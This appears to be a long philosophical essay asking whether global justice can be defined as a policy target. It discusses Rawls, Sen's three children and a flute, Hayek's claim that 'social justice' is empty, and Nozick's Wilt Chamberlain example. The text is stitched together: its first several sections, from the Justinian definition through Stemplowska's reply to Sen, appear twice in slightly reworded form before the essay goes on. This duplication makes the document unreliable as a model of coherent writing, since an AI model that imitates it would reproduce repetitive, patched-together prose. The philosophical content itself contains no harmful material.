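# Can a policy deliver justice for the whole world, and is justice for the world a definable goal?

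## What does it mean to say that justice cannot be defined for a policy?

Justice is the part of morality that deals with what people can claim as a right, rather than what they can only hope for from others' kindness. People apply the word to single acts, court judgments and tax systems, and also to the global distribution of wealth and opportunities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* takes its core definition from the Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century code of Roman law, where justice is the constant will to give each person their due. On that definition, a government wrongs people when it withholds what they are due, but not when it merely fails to be generous.

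Some writers doubt that any policy could deliver justice to everyone on Earth, because they think nobody can say what justice for billions of people would be. They conclude that a planner, however intelligent, would have no goal to aim at. This definability objection is different from the familiar complaint that governments lack money, will or information.

### Kinds of justice, and the idea they share

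Distributive justice concerns how to share goods among people who all have claims on them. Aristotle's example was a shortage of flutes, which he thought should go to the best players. Philosophers now ask similar questions about property law and taxation, within one country or across all of them. Corrective justice concerns what a wrongdoer owes a victim. If Bill steals Alice's computer, he must give it back, even if Alice already had more than her fair share. The two kinds of justice can conflict, because repairing every old theft might upset an otherwise fair distribution.

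Procedural justice concerns how a decision is made. The American philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by their relation to a just result. Some guarantee one. If whoever cuts the cake must take the last slice, the slices will be equal. Others usually produce one, as when a criminal trial convicts the guilty and acquits the innocent, but they sometimes fail. Rawls called a third kind pure procedural justice. An example is a coin toss to decide which team bats first. Neither team has a claim to go first, so the result is fair only because the toss was fair. A policy built on this model would not need to describe a just outcome.

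The objection that justice cannot be defined is mainly about distributive justice, where a planner must decide who gets what share. But Vallentyne, in *Distributive Justice*, lists several other common senses of "justice" and warns against arguing about what makes something just before settling which sense is meant.

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) distinguishes the concept of justice from the various conceptions of it, a distinction Rawls took from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The concept is that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. Two people with opposed politics can agree on this because it leaves "arbitrary" and "proper" open to interpretation. A conception specifies which differences between people matter and which division of advantages is right. Rawls wrote that the distinction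 "settles no important questions".

Distinguishing the concept of justice from conceptions of it helps to locate the objection. The concept has had a usable definition since Justinian. There are also many conceptions, and Rawls describes a conception of social justice as a standard for assessing how a society's main institutions distribute things, which is close to what a policy designer means by a target. So anyone who claims that justice cannot be defined needs to explain what is wrong with the existing definitions. An obvious possible problem with Rawls's own conception is its scope. He developed it for a single society, imagined as closed off from all others, and he warned that the law of nations might require different principles.

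### The argument in steps

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the definability objection runs:

1. To deliver something by policy, people need a target, meaning a stated goal against which they design the policy and judge its results.
2. A goal can serve as a target only if someone can specify it well enough to tell success from failure.
3. Nobody can specify what justice for billions of people would be.
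4. No gain in knowledge, intelligence or computing power would supply the specification.
5. So no policy, whoever or whatever designs it, can deliver justice for the world.

Several prominent thinkers have held views similar to parts of this argument. Late in life, Rawls accepted that reasonable citizens will hold a family of different conceptions of justice. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that this left the choice of institutions badly undetermined, since actual institutions "would demand one specific resolution of the principles of justice". His reply is close to the first two premises, although Sen himself chose to compare the available options instead of searching for a perfectly just arrangement. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber came close to premise 3 in 1973, when they denied that a plural society has any objective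 definition of equity.

Without premise 4, the objection would be only that the work is unfinished, and a person or machine could still produce the missing specification next year. To assess the premise, we need to know exactly what the planner lacks.

### Knowledge, computation, definition

A government official has to decide how much food to store for a future emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this as an example of a decision that doesn't raise a question of justice, because everybody wants the same thing, which is to have enough food during the emergency. The official doesn't know how bad the emergency will be or how long it will last, so better forecasts would directly help.

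Suppose a courier with twenty parcels knows every address and distance and wants to find the shortest route. The twenty stops can be made in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, far too many to try one by one. The courier has all the facts and a clear goal but not enough computing power, so a faster computer or a better method would help.

A school offers a prize for the best pupil. The register contains all the marks, and a teacher can add them up in a few minutes. One girl has the highest average, while a boy who started near the bottom has improved more than anyone. The teacher cannot settle who is best because nobody has decided what "best" means, and more marks or faster addition would not help. The objection that justice cannot be defined for a policy is only about this lack of a definition, not about a lack of information or slow calculation.

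The head teacher can solve the school's problem, however, by announcing that the prize goes to the highest average. Defenders of the objection have a fairly good reason why a world planner could not do likewise. Encyclopedia.com's *Justice* points out that people can settle a dispute over an ordinary descriptive word like "tree" by agreeing on a definition and then checking the facts, and it distinguishes evaluative words from words of this kind. If a finance minister announces that "just" will now mean "maximises national income", a citizen who thought the tax system unjust has no reason to change her mind, and she will say that the minister has picked the wrong definition. Stipulating a meaning gives the planner a target, but whether that target is justice remains open.

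Real policies usually have several shortages at once, so it is easy to mistake one for another. Two ministers arguing over a food subsidy may disagree about what the poor are owed, or only about whether the subsidy will reach them.

### Five complaints under one phrase

"Justice cannot be defined" can mean several things, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the others.

- Talk of justice at this scale has no meaning. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought "social justice" as meaningless a phrase as "a moral stone". Jeremy Bentham, the early utilitarian, can sound similar, since he called justice an imaginary personage. But Bentham thought the word stood in for the dictates of utility, and utility would give a planner a definite goal.
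- The word is vague. It has clear cases and blurred edges. A rule that everyone should have enough plainly condemns leaving people to starve, and it is much less plain where "enough" begins.
- The word has several fairly exact meanings, and they conflict. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, sort Western thought into six incompatible conceptions by asking on what basis people can claim goods, who can claim them and which goods are at stake. On the free-market conception a just distribution is whatever voluntary exchange produces. Socialists distribute by need, and utilitarians look for the largest total of well-being. The planner here has too many definitions, not too few.
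- Nobody can measure it. Two planners may both want to improve the position of the worst off and still disagree about what to count. Rawls counted "primary goods", all-purpose means such as income and rights. Sen (2008), in a lecture also titled *The Idea of Justice*, objected that a disabled person can do far less with the same income than an able-bodied one, and he preferred to count capabilities, roughly what people are actually able to do and be. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) traces this dispute to a lecture that Sen gave in 1979, and notes that a measure of justice need not be a number at all.
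- People do not agree on it. Each person may have a definite conception while no conception commands general assent. Rawls regarded this as the normal state of existing societies.

Some of these complaints are much more serious than others. If the phrase is meaningless, there is nothing for a planner to find out and nothing for citizens to agree on. If the only problem is that people disagree, each of them has a possible target, and the open question is whose to use. Premise 4 also looks stronger on some readings than on others. A much more capable planner might well find better ways to measure how people fare, but it is hard to see how more computing power would make a theory of need and a theory of free exchange recommend the same distribution.

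How exact a target must be also depends on its use. The most ambitious use is to maximise, which means picking an option that no other option beats. To do this, a planner must be able to compare that option with every other. A second use is to rank the particular options available, which can be possible even if the definition of the target has some gaps. Sen's example in the 2008 lecture compared the United States as it then was, with more than 40 million people lacking medical insurance, to the same country with only that defect corrected. Neither society is perfectly just, yet few people would call them equally just. The least demanding use is to rule options out. To reject slavery, a legislator needs to know that it is unjust, but can remain quite unsure what else is.

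So premise 3 could be true of justice as something to maximise but false of justice as a reason to rule things out. This means that "justice cannot guide policy" does not follow from "we cannot say what perfect justice is" alone.

### Three children and a flute

Sen's best-known example isolates the lack of a definition of justice. Three children, Anne, Bob and Carla, are quarrelling over a flute, and you have to decide who gets it. Anne is the only one who can play it. Bob is so poor that he has no toys, while the other two have plenty. Carla spent months making the flute, and the others tried to take it from her just as she finished. Nobody disputes these facts. Sen observes that if you had heard only one child, you would have found that child's case strong.

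Theorists of different schools each find the answer obvious, but they disagree about what it is. An economic egalitarian, who wants to narrow the gap between rich and poor, would give the flute to Bob. A libertarian, who believes people have a right to what they make, would give it to Carla. Some Marxists would agree, because they believe workers are entitled to what their labour produces. A utilitarian has the hardest choice. Anne will probably get the most pleasure from the flute, since she can play, but Bob has so little that his gain in happiness might be larger. Letting people keep what they make may also encourage them to make more, which favours Carla.

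Some of the utilitarian's difficulty is a lack of knowledge. With a perfect measure of the children's happiness and a good forecast of incentives, the utilitarian could calculate who should get the flute. The result would not persuade the libertarian, who thinks Carla's right holds regardless. More information can settle a question within one conception of justice without resolving the conflict between conceptions. As Sen points out, all three children agree that having the flute is a benefit, so they are disagreeing about the principle that should govern who gets benefits, not about how to measure advantage. The example therefore supports the complaint about conflicting meanings, and with it the complaint about lack of agreement, but not the idea that justice is meaningless.

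Sen concludes only that we may not be able to identify, without some arbitrariness, one of these arguments as the one that must always prevail. There are several reasons not to draw a stronger conclusion from the case.

In *Sen's Modest Justice*, Stemplowska (2014) argues against Sen that disagreement among impartial people does not prove there is no right answer, because people who reject a principle may be mistaken. If justice reached no further than what people already accept, nobody who disagreed in the proper manner could be wrong about it, which she finds too good to be true. I think her logic is right, but it gives little practical help to a planner who cannot tell who is mistaken.

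## What does it mean to say that justice cannot be defined for a policy?

Justice is the part of morality that deals with what people can claim as a right, rather than what they can only hope for from others' kindness. People apply the word to single acts, court judgments, tax systems and the way the whole world divides its wealth and opportunities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* takes its core definition from the Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century code of Roman law, which defines justice as the constant will to give each person their due. On that definition, a government wrongs people when it withholds what they are due, but not when it merely fails to be generous.

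Some writers doubt that any policy could deliver justice to everyone on Earth. They hold that nobody can say what justice for billions of people would be, so even a very clever planner would have nothing to aim at. This definability objection is different from the familiar complaint that governments lack money, will or information.

### Kinds of justice, and the idea they share

Distributive justice concerns how to share goods among people who all have claims on them. Aristotle, for example, thought that when flutes are scarce, they should go to the best players. Philosophers now ask the same sort of question about property law and taxation, within one country or across all of them. Corrective justice concerns a wrongdoer and a victim. If Bill steals Alice's computer, he must give it back, even if Alice was already richer than a fair distribution would have made her. The two kinds of justice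 can conflict, because repairing every old theft might upset an otherwise fair distribution.

Procedural justice concerns how a decision is made. The American philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by how they relate to a just result. Some guarantee a just result, as when whoever cuts the cake must take the last slice and so cuts equal slices. A criminal trial usually convicts the guilty and acquits the innocent, but not always. When a coin toss decides which team bats first, neither team has a claim to go first, so the result is fair only because the toss was. Rawls called this last case pure procedural justice. A policy built on that model would not need to describe a just outcome.

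The objection that justice cannot be defined is mainly about distributive justice, where a planner sets shares. But Vallentyne, in *Distributive Justice*, lists several common senses of "justice" and warns against arguing over what makes something just before settling which sense is meant.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes the concept of justice from the various conceptions of it, a distinction he took from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The concept is that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. Two people with opposed politics can agree on this because it leaves "arbitrary" and "proper" open. A conception specifies which differences between people matter and which division of advantages is the right one. Rawls wrote that the distinction "settles no important questions".

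Distinguishing the concept of justice from particular conceptions of it helps clarify the objection that justice cannot be defined. The concept has had a usable definition since Justinian. There are also many conceptions, and Rawls describes a conception of social justice as a standard for assessing how a society's main institutions distribute things, which is close to what a policy designer means by a target. Anyone who makes that objection therefore needs to explain what is wrong with the existing definitions. For Rawls's own conception, an obvious candidate is its limited scope. He developed it for a single society, imagined as closed off from all others, and warned that the law of nations might require different principles.

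### The argument in steps

As a list of premises with a conclusion, the definability objection runs:

1. To deliver something by policy, people need a target, meaning a stated goal against which they design the policy and judge its results.
2. A goal can serve as a target only if someone can specify it well enough to tell success from failure.
3. Nobody can specify what justice for billions of people would be.
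4. No gain in knowledge, intelligence or computing power would supply the specification.
5. So no policy, whoever or whatever designs it, can deliver justice for the world.

Several thinkers have made claims similar to parts of this argument. In his later writings Rawls accepted that reasonable citizens will hold a family of different conceptions of justice. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that this left the choice of institutions seriously indeterminate, since actual institutions "would demand one specific resolution of the principles of justice". This is close to the first two premises, although Sen responded by comparing the available options and giving up the search for a perfectly just arrangement. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber came close to premise 3 when they denied that a plural society has any objective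 definition of equity.

Without premise 4, the objection would be only that no one has produced the missing specification yet, and a person or machine might still do so. To assess the premise, we need to know exactly what the planner lacks.

### Knowledge, computation, definition

A government official has to decide how much food to store for a future emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to mark where questions of justice give way to other questions, because everyone shares the goal of having enough to eat during the emergency. The official's problem is not knowing how bad the emergency will be or how long it will last, and better forecasts would help directly.

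A courier with twenty parcels knows every address and distance and wants the shortest route. The stops can be made in about 2.4 quintillion orders, far too many to try one by one. The courier has all the facts and a clear goal but not enough computation, so a faster machine or a better method would help.

Suppose a school offers a prize for the best pupil. A teacher has all the marks and can add them up in a few minutes. One girl has the highest average, while a boy who started near the bottom has improved the most. More marks or faster addition would not settle who is best, because nobody has decided what "best" means. The definability objection is that justice lacks a definition in the same way.

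The school's problem is easy to solve, however, because the head teacher can announce that the prize goes to the highest average. Defenders of the objection need a reason why a world planner could not do the same, and there is a fairly good one. Encyclopedia.com's *Justice* points out that people can settle a dispute over an ordinary descriptive word like "tree" by agreeing on a definition and then checking the facts. Evaluative words such as "just" are different. If a finance minister announces that "just" will now mean "maximises national income", a citizen who thought the tax system unjust has no reason to change her mind. She will say that the minister has picked the wrong definition. A planner who stipulates a meaning has a definite goal, but it remains an open question whether that goal is justice.

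Real policies usually have several shortages at once, so it is easy to mistake one for another. Two ministers who disagree over a food subsidy may disagree about what the poor can rightfully claim, or only about whether the subsidy will reach them.

### Five complaints under one phrase

"Justice cannot be defined" can mean several things, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the others.

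- Talk of justice at this scale has no meaning. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought it as meaningless to speak of "social justice" as of a "moral stone". Jeremy Bentham, the early utilitarian, can sound similar, since he called justice an imaginary personage. But Bentham thought the word stood in for the dictates of utility, and utility would give a planner a definite goal.
- The word is vague. It has clear cases and blurred edges. A rule that everyone should have enough plainly condemns leaving people to starve, and it is much less plain where "enough" begins.
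- The word has several fairly exact meanings, and they conflict. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, sort Western thought into six incompatible conceptions by asking on what basis people can claim goods, who can claim them and which goods are at stake. On the free-market conception a just distribution is whatever voluntary exchange produces. Socialists distribute by need, and utilitarians look for the largest total of well-being. A planner in this position has too many definitions, not too few.
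- Nobody can measure it. Two planners may both want to improve the position of the worst off and still disagree about what to count. Rawls counted "primary goods", all-purpose means such as income and rights. Sen (2008), in a lecture also titled *The Idea of Justice*, objected that a disabled person can do far less with the same income than an able-bodied one, and he preferred to look at capabilities, roughly what people are actually able to do and be. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) traces this dispute to a lecture that Sen gave in 1979, and notes that a measure of justice need not be a number at all.
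- People do not agree on it. Each person may have a definite conception while no conception commands general assent. Rawls regarded this as the usual state of existing societies.

These complaints differ greatly in how serious they are. If the phrase is meaningless, a planner has nothing to find out and citizens have nothing to agree on. If people only disagree about what it means, each of them has a possible target, and the open question is whose to use. Premise 4 also looks stronger on some readings than on others. A much more capable planner might well find better ways to measure how people fare, but it is hard to see how extra computing power would make a theory of need and a theory of free exchange imply the same just distribution.

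How exact a target must be also depends on its use. The most ambitious use is to maximise, which means picking an option that no other option beats, so a planner must be able to compare the winner with every alternative. A target with some gaps can still rank the particular options available. Sen's example in the 2008 lecture compared the United States at the time, when more than 40 million people lacked medical insurance, with the same country after fixing only that problem. Neither society is perfectly just, yet few people would call them equally just. Ruling out an option requires even less. A legislator who knows that slavery is unjust can reject it while remaining quite unsure where else to draw the line between just and unjust.

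So premise 3 could be true if justice is something to maximise, but false if it is a reason to rule out some options. Even if we cannot say what perfect justice is, it does not follow that justice cannot guide policy.

### Three children and a flute

Sen's best-known example clearly isolates the lack of a definition of justice. Three children, Anne, Bob and Carla, are quarrelling over a flute, and an adult has to decide who gets it. Anne is the only one who can play it. Bob is so poor that he has no toys of his own, while the other two have plenty. Carla spent many months making the flute. None of the children disputes the others' facts. Sen observes that an adult who had heard only one of them would have found that child's case strong.

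Theorists of different schools give different answers, and each finds their own obvious. An economic egalitarian, who wants to narrow the gap between rich and poor, gives the flute to Bob. A libertarian gives it to Carla because people have a right to what they make, and a Marxist might reluctantly agree. A utilitarian has the hardest choice. Anne will probably get the most pleasure from the flute, since she can play it. But Bob has so little that he might gain more happiness from it, and letting people keep what they make may encourage them to make more, which favours Carla.

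The utilitarian's difficulty is partly a lack of knowledge. With a perfect measure of the children's happiness and a good forecast of incentives, the utilitarian could calculate who should get the flute. The result would not move the libertarian, who thinks that Carla's right holds whatever the calculation shows. More information can therefore settle a question within one conception of justice without resolving the conflict between conceptions. As Sen points out, all three children agree that having the flute is a benefit, but they disagree about the principle that should govern who gets benefits. The example therefore supports the complaint about conflicting meanings, and with it the complaint about lack of agreement, but not the idea that justice is meaningless.

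Sen concludes only that we may not be able to identify, without some arbitrariness, one of these arguments as the one that must always prevail. Readers may be tempted to draw a stronger conclusion from the case.

Disagreement among impartial people does not prove that there is no right answer, as Stemplowska (2014) argues against Sen in *Sen's Modest Justice*. People who reject a principle may be mistaken. If justice extended no further than what people already believe, nobody could be wrong about it as long as they disagreed in the appropriate way, which she suspects is too good to be true. Her reasoning seems right, but it gives little practical help to a planner who cannot tell who is mistaken.

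Extra facts can also settle the disagreement. Stemplowska notes that Sen himself expects agreement if one child needs the flute for a decent life. In *The Ideal and the Real*, a review of Sen's book in The New Republic, the philosopher Moshe Halbertal replaces the flute with a rare medicine that Carla has invented. Anne will die without it, and Carla will sell it only at an outrageous price. Few people would then think that the maker's claim should win regardless. Halbertal also raises problems for the other schools. A strict utilitarian would have grounds to take Bob's heart and liver to save the two girls, and an egalitarian who gives Bob everything Carla makes can expect her to stop making things.

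Halbertal concludes that each theory is partly right and goes wrong when its followers treat it as the whole truth. If so, the planner lacks a way to weigh several sound considerations against each other. That still leaves a gap in the definition, but a narrower one than if the planner had to choose between rival theories. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people already see partial truth in several theories. When the economist Paul Hufe's team had respondents determine a real person's monthly earnings, at sums from $500 to $5,700, most took intermediate positions on fairness, and fewer were strict egalitarians or strict libertarians.

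The example is also a poor model of policy in some respects. The flute cannot be divided and the adult chooses only once, whereas a government can arrange turns, pay Carla for her work or buy a second flute. Contributions are also harder to judge in practice. Carla made the flute alone, so her contribution is clear, but Sen admits that it is much harder to say who produced what when other people's labour and equipment are involved.

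Gilardone (2019) reads the story as part of Sen's search for partial agreements that people can reach by reasoning together, without a single theory that beats the rest. Adding a fourth child to the quarrel makes that reading plausible. Suppose Dan cannot play the flute, did not help make it, and already has plenty of toys. The egalitarian, the libertarian and the utilitarian can all agree that Dan should not get the flute, even though they still disagree about who should.

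## Is "social justice" an empty phrase?

The charge that "social justice" has no meaning would be the most damaging if true. Its best-known advocate is Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who won the Nobel Prize in 1974. He made the case in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), where he uses "social justice" to mean distributive justice. The book is part of a trilogy, *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, and in the preface to the 1982 one-volume edition he recalled that his first draft had argued only that people would never agree on what social justice required and that setting pay by it would make the market unworkable. He then tried to make the best case he could for the ideal, found that the case failed, and concluded that the people who used the phrase did not know what they meant by it.

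### Only conduct can be just

Hayek held that, strictly speaking, only human conduct can be just or unjust. We can call a situation unjust only if we hold someone responsible for causing it or allowing it to happen. A child born with a physical defect has suffered a misfortune, but it makes no sense to call the birth unjust unless we blame a personal creator. On this view, a government can be just or unjust because organisations can act, but a society cannot be either because it has no will and makes no decisions.

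In a market, each person's income depends on the choices of many buyers, sellers and rivals, most of whom never meet. A fisherman's earnings may halve because strangers in another country have started eating more chicken, though nobody decided that he should have less. Hayek called such an arrangement a spontaneous order, meaning a pattern that arises when people follow general rules without anyone aiming at the result. He compared it to a game of skill and luck, in which we can insist that nobody cheats but it would be silly to demand that the final score be just.

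Hayek called the phrase "social justice" nonsense rather than an error, and compared it to "a moral stone". A stone can be heavy or jagged, but not moral or immoral. In the same way, if only conduct can be just or unjust, and a market distribution is nobody's conduct, then calling the distribution unjust applies the word to the wrong kind of thing.

Hayek thought people could approach ordinary justice without being able to define it, roughly by recognising injustices and removing them one after another. He denied that they could approach social justice this way, because nobody exists who could commit the injustice, and no rules of individual conduct would give everyone the right share.

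Hayek thought "social justice" meaningless only in a society whose members choose their own work. He agreed that if an army regularly gives the filthy jobs to one of two equally able soldiers, justice requires some compensation. A miner who sells his labour to whoever pays best has no such claim, however unpleasant the work, because no superior assigned him to it. So the phrase has a meaning inside an organization that hands out tasks and rewards, and Hayek said as much about a command economy.

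Hayek separately asked whether a government could impose pay based on merit or need and still have a market. He again answered no, because people learn from wages where others want their work, so an authority that set wages by desert would have to order people into jobs. He expected every group to press for its own share until the state controlled everything. Lukes (1997), in *Social Justice*, divides Hayek's case into six claims: that the idea is meaningless, religious, self-contradictory and ideological, that nobody can realise it to any degree, and that aiming at it must destroy all liberty. The last claim is a prediction about politics. Lister (2011), in *The ‘Mirage’ of Social Justice*, finds it implausible that nothing stable could exist between a minimal state and a totalitarian one. Hayek's prediction, if right, would give people a reason not to pursue social justice, but it would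 not show that the phrase lacks meaning.

### Keeping the rules is something people do

Hayek's argument depends on what counts as conduct, and Lister points out that Hayek changes his answer within a few pages. He first says that a situation can be unjust if someone is responsible for "allowing it to come about". He soon drops responsibility for allowing things and says that only situations created by human will can be just or unjust. On this second view, there is nothing to judge if nobody intended or foresaw that A would have much and B little. But a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has done wrong, even though he did not make the current. Similarly, if somebody has a duty to relieve B's poverty, leaving B poor can be unjust even if nobody planned it. Lukes makes the same point, and Lister cites the political theorist Raymond Plant in support of it.

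Hayek could reply that nobody has such a duty regarding market incomes. He may be right, but this is a moral claim about what people owe each other. It needs a moral argument, which an analysis of the word "just" cannot provide.

People also choose the rules of a market, at least once legislators start revising them. Lister's examples, some of which come from the theorist David Miller, include laws on hiring discrimination, the rights of landlords and tenants, cartels and inheritance. Each of these laws affects who does well in the market without abolishing it. David Johnston, another critic, argues that legislators can more or less predict those effects. Adam Swift, whose textbook reply Cowen (2020) summarises, holds that citizens can share responsibility for outcomes that their political decisions produce or permit.

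Hayek's own wording helps his critics. "We consent to retain, and agree to enforce, uniform rules", he wrote of the market, and consenting and enforcing are human actions. He even granted that complaints about market outcomes contain one real accusation, that we tolerate a system where everyone may choose an occupation and nobody controls the results. He answered that this system has greatly improved everyone's chances of getting what they want. That may be an excellent reason for keeping it, but by offering a reason Hayek accepted that keeping the system could be right or wrong, and he proposed to judge it by whether it improves people's chances.

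A follower of Hayek could still object that legislators cannot know what their rules will do to a particular fisherman. Vallier's *Hayekian Social Justice* distinguishes "local" from "holistic" social justice. Local social justice would judge specific economic outcomes, such as that fisherman's income, and Hayek's argument works fairly well against it. Holistic social justice consists of principles for the social order as a whole. Predictions about general patterns are enough for judging rules at that level. A parliament that abolishes inheritance tax cannot know which family will be the richest in fifty years, but it can reasonably expect large fortunes to pass down more nearly intact.

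Hayek himself made judgments of this kind. He wrote that legislators clearly ought to correct any bias that past law had introduced for or against particular groups. *Is Social Justice a Mirage?*, a chapter in a 2023 collection from the Independent Institute, extends this point, arguing that a thorough critique of social justice has to deal with rules that predictably favour some players over others.

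### Wrongs that nobody planned

A minority can be shut out of work without any legislator's involvement. This would happen if every employer in a town privately preferred not to hire its members, even if no employer wanted them to be destitute and each assumed that someone else would give them work. Hayek regarded the choice of whom to deal with as an essential part of freedom, even when a refusal causes great harm. If each refusal is permissible, his theory gives no grounds for calling the minority's exclusion unjust.

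Levy, in *Social Injustice and Spontaneous Orders*, thinks Hayek was right to see rules such as paying debts, keeping contracts and not stealing as the core of the Western idea of justice, but wrong to think they are the whole of it. Levy also thinks recent philosophy has tended to lose sight of these rules. He uses Hayek's best-known idea, a theory of how large patterns emerge from many separate actions, against him, because it helps to explain how a society can oppress a group without anyone having planned to do so. Slavery is a similar problem for anyone who trusts rules because they evolved. Lister notes that slavery seems to have been common in history, and that groups may outcompete others by adopting very unpleasant norms.

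In the 1990s the philosopher Edward Feser defended Hayek against Johnston, who had offered an example of an injustice for which no agent was responsible. In *Hayek, social justice, and the market*, Feser answered that the example was not plausible even at first sight, that pursuing social justice differs in crucial ways from pursuing other social goals, and that Johnston had confused Hayek's case against social justice with his case for the market. Feser is right that Hayek made two separate cases. He could also say that each employer in the town acts unjustly, so that someone is responsible for every injustice. But then the minority suffers one large injustice committed by several hundred employers, which is close to what most people mean by a social injustice.

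Feser later changed his mind. A web essay also titled *Social Justice* quotes a lecture he gave after he began to abandon libertarianism. As a friendly critic, he told admirers of Hayek and of the economist Murray Rothbard that both men were wrong to reject the idea of social justice as incoherent.

Martin also defends the claim that the phrase is empty, restating the argument from spontaneous order in *The Mantle of Justice*. According to this argument, individuals and firms have aims, so justice applies to their conduct, but the market as a whole has no direction or coherent set of goals. If "social" only means "between people", it adds nothing, since all justice is social in that sense. The restatement is fair, but it leaves open who is responsible for the rules under which individuals and firms act.

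Cowen instead defends Hayek's caution more than his claim that "social justice" is meaningless. If people share the blame for bad results of the institutions they take part in, he argues, they should also share the credit for good ones, and most of the good comes from ordinary work, family life and civil society. He also gives reformers a useful warning not to assume that any feature of society without a clear rational justification must be unjust. But anyone who defends an institution by weighing the good it does against the harm is no longer claiming that judging it is meaningless.

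### A minimum income, and agreement with Rawls

Hayek saw no reason why the government of a free society should not guarantee everyone a minimum income. It would have to pay this outside the market, to people who could not earn enough to live on, without interfering with wages. The guarantee might be justified as insurance that everyone has an interest in buying, or because people might feel a clear moral duty to help those who cannot help themselves.

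Adam James Tebble, whose 2009 critique Cowen reports, argues that Hayek contradicts himself by permitting a small welfare state on moral grounds that he dismisses elsewhere. To be consistent, Hayek would have to argue for a much more radical free market. Tebble allows that the charge of meaninglessness may have some force against people who call market outcomes unjust in themselves. But he argues that a government can still meaningfully correct those outcomes afterwards to meet some standard.

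Hayek has a partial defence against the charge of contradiction, because he did not say that the poor could claim the minimum as a right, and a duty to help them may be one of charity rather than justice. In an appendix, however, he wrote that a compulsory government creates "a claim in justice to shares in the services of government". So once a state pays a minimum income, a citizen whom it arbitrarily leaves out has suffered an injustice on Hayek's own account. She would still have no claim under his theory that the state should start such a scheme.

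His remarks on Rawls are even harder to reconcile with the polemic. He described their differences as "more verbal than substantial". He had found a 1963 passage in which Rawls gave up trying to pick out particular distributions as just. Rawls wrote there that the principles of justice set constraints on institutions, and that if the institutions satisfy them, people may accept whatever distribution results. Hayek said this was more or less what he had been trying to argue, and regretted only that Rawls used the term "social justice" for it.

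It is not clear that Hayek had understood Rawls. Levy suspects that Hayek may have known Rawls's articles of the 1960s better than *A Theory of Justice*, and Hayek recalled hesitating over whether to publish his own volume without taking full account of the book. As Lister observes, Rawls judges institutions partly by how they distribute things, which brings distributive justice back at the level of the rules. Hayek held a similar view. He thought the best society was the one in which we would choose to place our children if a lottery decided their position, a test that resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance. He then compared societies by their distributions, expecting most people to prefer an industrial society with good prospects for the majority to one with a splendid aristocracy and many farm labourers.

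Lister concludes that Hayek was really objecting to reward according to individual merit. Prices have to respond to luck and changing tastes, so no market can pay people what they morally deserve. A government could still provide fair opportunities, or raise the lowest position as far as possible, since neither aim requires assessing merit. This reading fits well with Hayek's minimum income, but it is probably a little too generous. Hayek denied that there were practicable standards of "merit, deserts, or needs", and in an earlier book, *The Constitution of Liberty*, he objected to every deliberately chosen pattern of distribution, equal or unequal.

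### Wilt Chamberlain's quarter

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the most famous argument against all patterns of distribution in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks readers to start with any distribution they think just, such as equal shares for everyone. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each home ticket. Over the season, a million people gladly pay to watch him. He ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else, so the distribution no longer fits the original pattern.

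Everyone was entitled to their money at the start, and each spectator chose to spend 25 cents on basketball. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust. To preserve the old one, a government would have to stop people from making such payments or keep taking away the proceeds. Tomasi, in *Free market fairness*, traces this line of thought back through Hayek to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that if possessions were made equal, people's different degrees of "art, care, or industry" would immediately upset the equality.

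Nozick's Chamberlain example is most effective against principles that require an exact pattern of distribution. If the goal is only that nobody falls below a decent minimum, a million people can each give Chamberlain 25 cents without upsetting it, provided they can all spare the money. A government could also announce before the season that it will take 40 cents of every dollar anyone earns above $50,000. It would then collect $80,000 from Chamberlain and leave him with $170,000, without forbidding any ticket sales. Nozick would object that the money is Chamberlain's and that taxing earnings resembles forced labour. But this assumes that the spectators owned their money so completely that they could pass it on free of tax, which is part of what egalitarians deny.

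Nozick had a definition of justice. In his view, people hold something justly if they acquired it fairly from nature or received it through a voluntary transfer from someone who held it justly, and past violations call for repair. He thought his opponents had chosen the wrong definition, so his argument does not support the view that justice has no definition. His example works only because their definition is clear enough for a reader to see when free exchange has violated it.

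### A policy has authors

The definability objection concerns a policy designed to deliver justice to the world. Such a policy is conduct, whether a parliament votes for it, governments agree to it by treaty, or a planner orders it. Hayek wrote that government "certainly ought to be just in all it does". So even if his category argument succeeds against complaints about an undesigned market, it fails against judgments about whether a global tax or a plan for sharing out vaccines is just. A planner powerful enough to set everyone's share would turn the world economy into an organization, and Hayek thought distributive justice had a meaning within organizations.

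Hayek accepted this consequence, in a passage that his critics seldom use. He wrote that if we take for granted a power able to assign shares of the social product, how to divide it becomes a genuine question of justice. It would then even be reasonable to start from equal shares and ask for reasons to depart from them. He added that prevailing morals do not answer the question, and he thought people should first ask whether it is moral to subject anyone to such a power.

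Hayek also complained that appeals to social justice do not help decide what a nurse should earn compared with a butcher, or a deep-sea diver compared with a sewer cleaner. He claimed that public-spirited people had spent nearly a century looking for principles to settle wage disputes without producing a single usable rule. Barbara Wootton, an experienced arbitrator, admitted that nobody knew what justice was in this context. Hayek thought it was immediately obvious that no recognised standard existed across national borders, and he remarked that the trade unions that called most loudly for social justice at home were regularly the first to reject the claims of foreigners.

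This comes close to premise 3 of the definability objection, but it is a complaint about missing agreement and criteria, and a question can have a clear meaning even if nobody knows the answer. Hayek's examples also come mostly from setting pay for particular jobs, which is about the hardest task for a theory of justice. A guaranteed minimum income, which he proposed, does not require anyone to rank nurses and butchers.

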